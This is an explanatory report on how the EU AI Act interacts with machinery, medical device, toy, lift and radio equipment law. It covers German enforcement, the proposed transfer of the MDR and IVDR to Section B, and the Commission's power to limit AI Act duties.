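In Germany, the state authorities that enforce machinery law also supervise high-risk AI in machines. The German implementing law took effect on 29 July 2026, two days after the Omnibus. It makes the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal regulator for networks such as telecoms and energy, the default authority for the AI Act. For products in Section A, the existing product authorities also enforce the AI Act. According to Bundesnetzagentur (2026), this lets companies in such sectors keep the contacts they already know.

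The law gives the machinery authorities expert help with AI but no new powers over it. A coordination centre at the Bundesnetzagentur must support them with complex AI decisions when they ask, and the Federal Institute for Occupational Safety and Health contributes specialist knowledge. *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2026) shows that the Bundestag's digital committee added the Machinery Regulation to both provisions on 10 June, six days before the European Parliament adopted the transfer.

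The transfer may give some manufacturers a second supervisor. A robot might have a self-learning vision model and a chatbot that explains error codes. If machinery had stayed in Section A, the machinery authority would have supervised both. Now it supervises the vision model under machinery law. The chatbot's transparency duties still come from the AI Act, and the Bundesnetzagentur appears to supervise them as the default authority.

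The two authorities could also disagree about whether the vision model is high-risk. Article 6(1) of the AI Act governs that question, but the answer will determine which machinery requirements apply. Simmons & Simmons note that the German law has no binding procedure for resolving such conflicts. The Bundestag committee added a review of the supervisory structure within 18 months, so the government should report on any early problems before the new machinery requirements apply.

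### How industry judges the result

The industry federation BDI welcomed the May agreement. BDI's *AI Act Omnibus* said that machinery AI would "no longer be automatically classified as high-risk" and that this would significantly reduce overlapping requirements. The first claim is wrong, because classification was never automatic and Article 6(1) still applies to machinery. BDI was more cautious about the Omnibus as a whole and expected the relief to depend on how the EU specifies and implements the new provisions.

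Before the final deal, the mechanical engineering association VDMA warned that a "halfway solution" might be worse than the original rules. It was commenting on a compromise that would have kept machinery in Section A, not on the law as adopted. The final text met VDMA's main demand by moving the Machinery Regulation out of Section A. But VDMA had also opposed adding wording about changes to the essential health and safety requirements, and the new Article 8 includes such wording.

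Its warning could still prove right if the Commission copies the AI Act's articles into Annex III alongside the existing rules on self-evolving machines. Manufacturers would then have to reconcile two sets of rules within one law, and would still need the AI Act to classify their systems. If the Commission merges the rules instead, a robot maker could use one risk assessment and one set of logs to meet both sets of requirements.

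## Will medical devices also leave the AI Act's direct rules?

Medical devices may leave the AI Act's direct rules, but legislators have not decided yet. The July 2026 law kept the MDR and IVDR in Section A, so high-risk AI in medical devices must meet Articles 9 to 15 from 2 August 2028. A separate bill would move both laws to Section B, and the European Parliament's health committee adopted its position on that bill on 3 December 2026. The European Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 which AI Act duties it will limit for products still in Section A.

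### What the Commission's bill would change

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), numbered COM(2025) 1023, is mainly a reform of medical device law. The Commission argues that certification times are unpredictable and that some requirements are out of proportion to the risk. These problems can lead manufacturers, especially the small and medium-sized companies that make up about 90% of the industry, to withdraw devices.

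Article 4 of the bill moves the MDR and IVDR from Section A to Section B of Annex I to the AI Act. The July law doesn't prevent this, because a later regulation can amend the same annex again. After the political deal in May, Taylor Wessing expected the device reform to become the main forum for settling how the AI Act and the device rules fit together.

The bill also gives the Commission a way to replace the AI Act's requirements. The German Medical Association (2026), which represents the country's doctors, quotes the text in a position paper. A new Article 5(7) of the MDR would let the Commission amend the general safety and performance requirements in Annex I by delegated act, for example to address "emerging risks or technologies". Under Article 5(8), whenever the Commission uses this power for high-risk AI, it would have to "take into account" Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act.

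The Commission would therefore have to consider those articles if it wrote rules on medical AI, but it would not have to write any. This is much weaker than its duty for machinery:

| | Machinery, under the July 2026 law | Medical devices, under the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Must the Commission add AI requirements? | Yes | No, but it may |
| Deadline | 2 August 2028 | None |
| Link to the AI Act | The new rules must reflect the relevant requirements | The Commission must take the requirements into account |
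| AI Act articles covered | 8 to 15, 17, 19, 72 and 73 | 8 to 15 |

The shorter list of articles matters less than the missing deadline, because the MDR already covers the subjects of the AI Act's Articles 17, 72 and 73: quality management, monitoring after sale and serious incidents. The main loss is Article 19, on keeping logs.

Hogan Lovells' *EU AI Act exemptions for medical devices* predicts that much of the AI Act's substance will return through Annex I of the MDR and through common specifications. Common specifications could be effective because the MDR requires manufacturers to follow them unless they can show that their own solution is at least as safe and effective. But the prediction depends on the Commission choosing to act. If the bill became law unchanged before August 2028 and the Commission added no such requirements, the provider of the mammography program would never have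 to meet Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act.

### A lower class for some software

The bill would also change Rule 11 of the MDR, which now puts software that informs diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or higher, however minor the condition. Under the new rule, the class would depend more on how serious the patient's situation is, so some low-risk programs could move down to class I.

That step down would usually also take a program's AI out of the high-risk class, because most class I devices need no notified body. For example, if an app that uses AI to choose exercises for mild back pain moved from class IIa to class I, it would fall outside Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act. It would also fall outside Article 5(8) of the MDR, which covers only high-risk AI.

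This would happen even if the legislators deleted Article 4 and kept the MDR in Section A. The mammography program would probably be unaffected, because a missed tumour can be fatal.

### Where the bill stands

Parliament's lead committee is the Committee on Public Health (SANT), and its rapporteur is Oliver Schenk, a German member of the European People's Party. The internal market committee, which also worked on the AI Act, gives only an opinion. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported on 25 November that Parliament would vote in December. Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten* then reported that SANT had adopted its position.

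The committee's decision on Article 4 is less clear. On the day of the vote, TÜV-Verband, the association of Germany's TÜV testing companies, warned that "exemptions from the AI Act" could create new risks for patients and said the committee had missed a chance to improve safety. This suggests the committee kept at least part of the transfer. The full Parliament still has to adopt a position. According to the Council of the European Union's June progress report, *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026), Parliament was aiming to do so in early 2027.

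The Council was further behind at that point. Its working party began examining the bill article by article on 23 March and had almost finished a first reading after four full-day meetings. Member states broadly welcomed the reform but had not agreed a common position. They still disagreed about the role of the European Medicines Agency, the supervision of notified bodies and lower fees for small manufacturers, among other things. The transfer is a small part of a large bill, so disputes unrelated to AI could delay it.

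According to the Council of the European Union, "several delegations" supported a single framework for AI-enabled medical devices. In April, the member states' ambassadors had been nearly unanimous against using the Omnibus to move any product law out of the AI Act's direct rules. The two positions are compatible because "several" is far from a majority, and because this bill amends the MDR itself and could add AI rules at the same time.

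Some governments wanted to add to the Commission's powers to set AI requirements for devices. Others raised general doubts about several of the bill's new delegated powers, which the Council's lawyers were examining. The final law could contain a firmer duty to regulate medical AI. But if the legislators cut back the power in Article 5(7) and kept Article 4, the Commission would have fewer ways to replace the rules that the transfer removes.

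### What Germany wants

The German government's position on Article 4 is uncertain, because the Council's report does not name the countries on either side. Germany clearly wants to reform device law. In November 2024 it signed a joint paper with eight other member states on changes to the MDR and IVDR. The European Commission cites that paper as one of the requests behind its bill. Slovenia also signed the paper but later opposed the transfer in the Omnibus, so signing it does not indicate a country's view on AI.

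Germany's statements on the Omnibus are inconsistent about medical devices. The February priority clause would have left the MDR and IVDR in Section A. Merz reportedly wanted medical technology out of the AI Act, while state secretary Markus Richter recommended moving only "industrial regulation". Schenk belongs to Merz's party, but he speaks for a parliamentary committee, not the government. Germany would probably accept the transfer, though it has not asked for it in its written proposals.

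### Would patients lose protection?

BVMed and Bitkom, the medical technology and digital industry associations, support the transfer to end overlapping requirements. Their case is stronger for medical devices than it was for machinery, because the Medical Device Regulation (MDR) has stricter rules on evidence, monitoring and outside assessment than machinery law does.

However, the same bill would loosen some of those safeguards. According to the Council of the European Union, it would make audits by notified bodies more flexible, change manufacturers' reporting duties and broaden the types of evidence they can use. Several governments were cautious about the combined effect. The case for replacing the AI Act with the MDR therefore has to rest on the MDR as the bill would amend it, not on the current version.

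The German Medical Association supports the bill's general aims but wants legislators to either delete Article 4 or write the AI Act's requirements into the MDR. Its main concern is Article 26 of the AI Act, which sets the duties of deployers. Under that article, a clinic that uses the mammography program would have to assign competent people to oversee it, make sure its input images are suitable, and report incidents. The MDR has no concept of a deployer, so these duties would disappear after a transfer.

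National law fills part of this gap. Germany's ordinance on operating medical devices, for example, allows only people with suitable training or experience to use them. But it doesn't specifically require a clinic to check whether an AI program can reliably read images from its new scanner. Other countries have their own rules.

The doctors also argue that physicians must always be able to oversee and override AI, because physicians are responsible for the whole course of diagnosis and treatment and cannot delegate that responsibility. They consider human oversight too important to leave to delegated acts. The objection is sound for clinics, because Annex I of the MDR sets requirements for devices, and the Commission could hardly use its power over that annex to impose duties on hospitals. The Commission could, however, require manufacturers to design software that a radiologist can override.

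If Article 4 remains, the German Medical Association wants two changes. The Commission would have to "include" the AI Act's requirements instead of taking them into account, and the transfer would not take effect until the new rules on medical AI apply. The second change would add a safeguard that the machinery law lacks. If the Commission was late, the AI Act would continue to apply, so there would be no gap.

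In its paper, the association also points out that the bill would delete the MDR's requirement that manufacturers have enough financial cover for liability claims. The bill would also end the joint liability of a foreign manufacturer's representative in the EU. If a defective program from outside the EU missed a tumour and its maker went bankrupt, the patient might have a valid claim and nobody to pay it. The doctors argue that lighter checks before sale call for stronger liability.

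TÜV-Verband's *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR*, published on 30 September as EU health ministers met in Dublin, warned against using the reform as a pretext to remove the AI rules for medical devices. The association said that Parliament and Council had agreed as recently as May to leave these devices fully under the AI Act. That is correct, but the Commission's bill was already pending, so the negotiators may have meant to leave the question to the health ministers rather than settle it. The association's members also have a commercial interest in AI assessments.

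### Medical AI on the Annex III list

Bitkom notes that some medical AI would stay high-risk after a transfer because Annex III of the AI Act covers its use. IPN's guide for device makers, *EU “Digital Omnibus on AI”*, also warns that some medical devices may fall under Annex III, which includes systems that assess emergency calls, prioritize ambulance dispatch, or triage patients in emergency care.

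Suppose a hospital uses a program that ranks people arriving in its emergency department by pulse, blood pressure and symptoms. The program is high-risk as a product because it is medical software under the MDR and needs a notified body. It is also high-risk because emergency triage is on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses. The mammography program and most other diagnostic software are not on that list.

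Whether the triage program would be exempt from the AI Act after a transfer depends on how a court reads Article 2(2). That article lists the provisions that apply to high-risk AI in Section B products, and the list does not include Article 6(2), the rule behind Annex III. A literal reading would therefore exempt the triage program from the Annex III requirements too.

Bitkom's reading makes more sense. Under the literal reading, a class I triage tool would have to meet the AI Act in full, because it is high-risk only through Annex III, while a more dangerous class IIb tool would be exempt. Legislators probably did not want that, and they could remove the doubt by adding a sentence to the bill.

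If Bitkom is right, a transfer could give the provider of the triage program more work. Currently, a Section A product that also falls under Annex III goes through only the sectoral procedure, which covers both laws. This rule does not extend to Section B, so after a transfer the provider would need its MDR certificate and would also have to carry out the AI Act's separate internal assessment, which involves no notified body. Industry wrongly said that Section A products already face this double assessment.

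The triage program's AI Act duties also start earlier, on 2 December 2027. A public hospital would have to assess the program's effect on fundamental rights before using it, for example, whether it ranks patients lower if they cannot describe their symptoms in the local language.

### Which duties the Commission can limit

Even without a transfer, makers of medical devices may get some relief under Article 2(13) of the AI Act. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must adopt delegated acts that specify where it will limit Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25. It can limit a duty only if the Section A law protects health, safety or fundamental rights at least as well as that duty does, and if the overall level of protection does not fall.

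The Commission must specify which AI systems and duties are affected, and the conditions and extent of each limit. A manufacturer cannot decide for itself that complying with the MDR is enough. The phrase "to the extent that" allows the Commission to lift part of a duty and keep the rest.

For the mammography program, the likely results are:

| AI Act duty | Could the Commission limit it? | Reason |
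|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | In part | The MDR covers risks to health and safety, but not discrimination that injures nobody |
| Training data (Article 10) | Unlikely | The MDR has no specific rule |
| Logs (Articles 12 and 19) | Unlikely | The MDR has no general duty |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | Unlikely | The MDR covers user error but does not name automation bias |
| Quality management (Article 17) | In large part | The MDR requires a similar system, but without procedures for managing data |
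| Keeping documents (Article 18) | Yes | Both laws require at least ten years |
| Importers and distributors (Articles 23 and 24) | Probably | The MDR has similar duties |
| Deployers (Article 26) | No | Outside the Commission's power |

The provider could analyse the risk of a missed tumour under the MDR alone, and a notified body would not have to check that analysis again under Article 9 of the AI Act. The provider would still have to examine whether the program works worse for some groups of women and document where its training images came from. This would remove much of the duplication and keep the AI-specific duties, which is close to what Germany's priority clause was meant to achieve.

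The timetable is tight but workable. Parliament and Council have three months to object to a delegated act under the AI Act, and either can extend that period by three months. If the Commission adopts the acts on the last permitted day, they will take effect between November 2027 and February 2028. Manufacturers will then have six to nine months before the duties begin, although many will already have designed their procedures.

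The device reform complicates this work. Article 2(13) covers only Section A, so any limits for medical devices would serve no purpose once the MDR moved to Section B. If legislators instead dropped Article 4 but relaxed the MDR's rules on audits and evidence, the Commission might have to check again whether the MDR protects patients as well as the AI Act does.

### Radio equipment, toys and lifts

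Nine product laws, including those on radio equipment, toys and lifts, would remain in Section A even if the MDR and IVDR left. Neither the July law nor the device bill would move them. In March, the European Parliament's press release *Artificial Intelligence Act* said Parliament's position would allow less stringent AI Act duties for products such as medical devices, radio equipment and toys. Article 2(13) is the only part of that approach that remains for the nine laws.

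The Commission has less room to limit AI Act duties for the other products than for medical devices, because their own rules are less detailed. It could probably limit duties on keeping documents or on importers, which are similar across EU product law, but it will have difficulty finding equivalents in those rules for Articles 10, 12 or 14 of the Act.

The comparison can be hard even where sectoral law is strict, as it is for lifts. The lift directive requires powered doors to have a device that prevents crushing. If AI detects hands in the doorway, a manufacturer could argue that this rule already demands a safe result, so rules about training data add no protection. The Commission could answer that tests before sale may not include a toddler's hand, and that Article 10 of the AI Act requires the provider to look for such gaps in the data. The Commission's argument is stronger, because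 Article 2(13) compares the AI Act's duty with what the other law requires, and the lift directive does not require anyone to examine the data.

Toy law contains even less that could replace the AI Act, because the new toy safety regulation sets no AI requirements. A ride-on car that uses AI to brake before a staircase could therefore have to meet nearly all of the AI Act's Articles 9 to 15 if it needs outside assessment.

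Makers of **radio equipment** gain more from other parts of the July law, such as the exclusion of products that need a notified body only because of the radio spectrum. The European Parliament and Council also added a rule to the AI Act that comes from the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of connected products. If a high-risk system meets that act's essential requirements and its declaration of conformity shows this, authorities must treat it as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act.

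Connected toys and lift controls can use the same shortcut, but medical devices cannot because the Cyber Resilience Act does not cover products under the MDR or IVDR. In June, member states were still discussing how far the device reform should adopt the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements.
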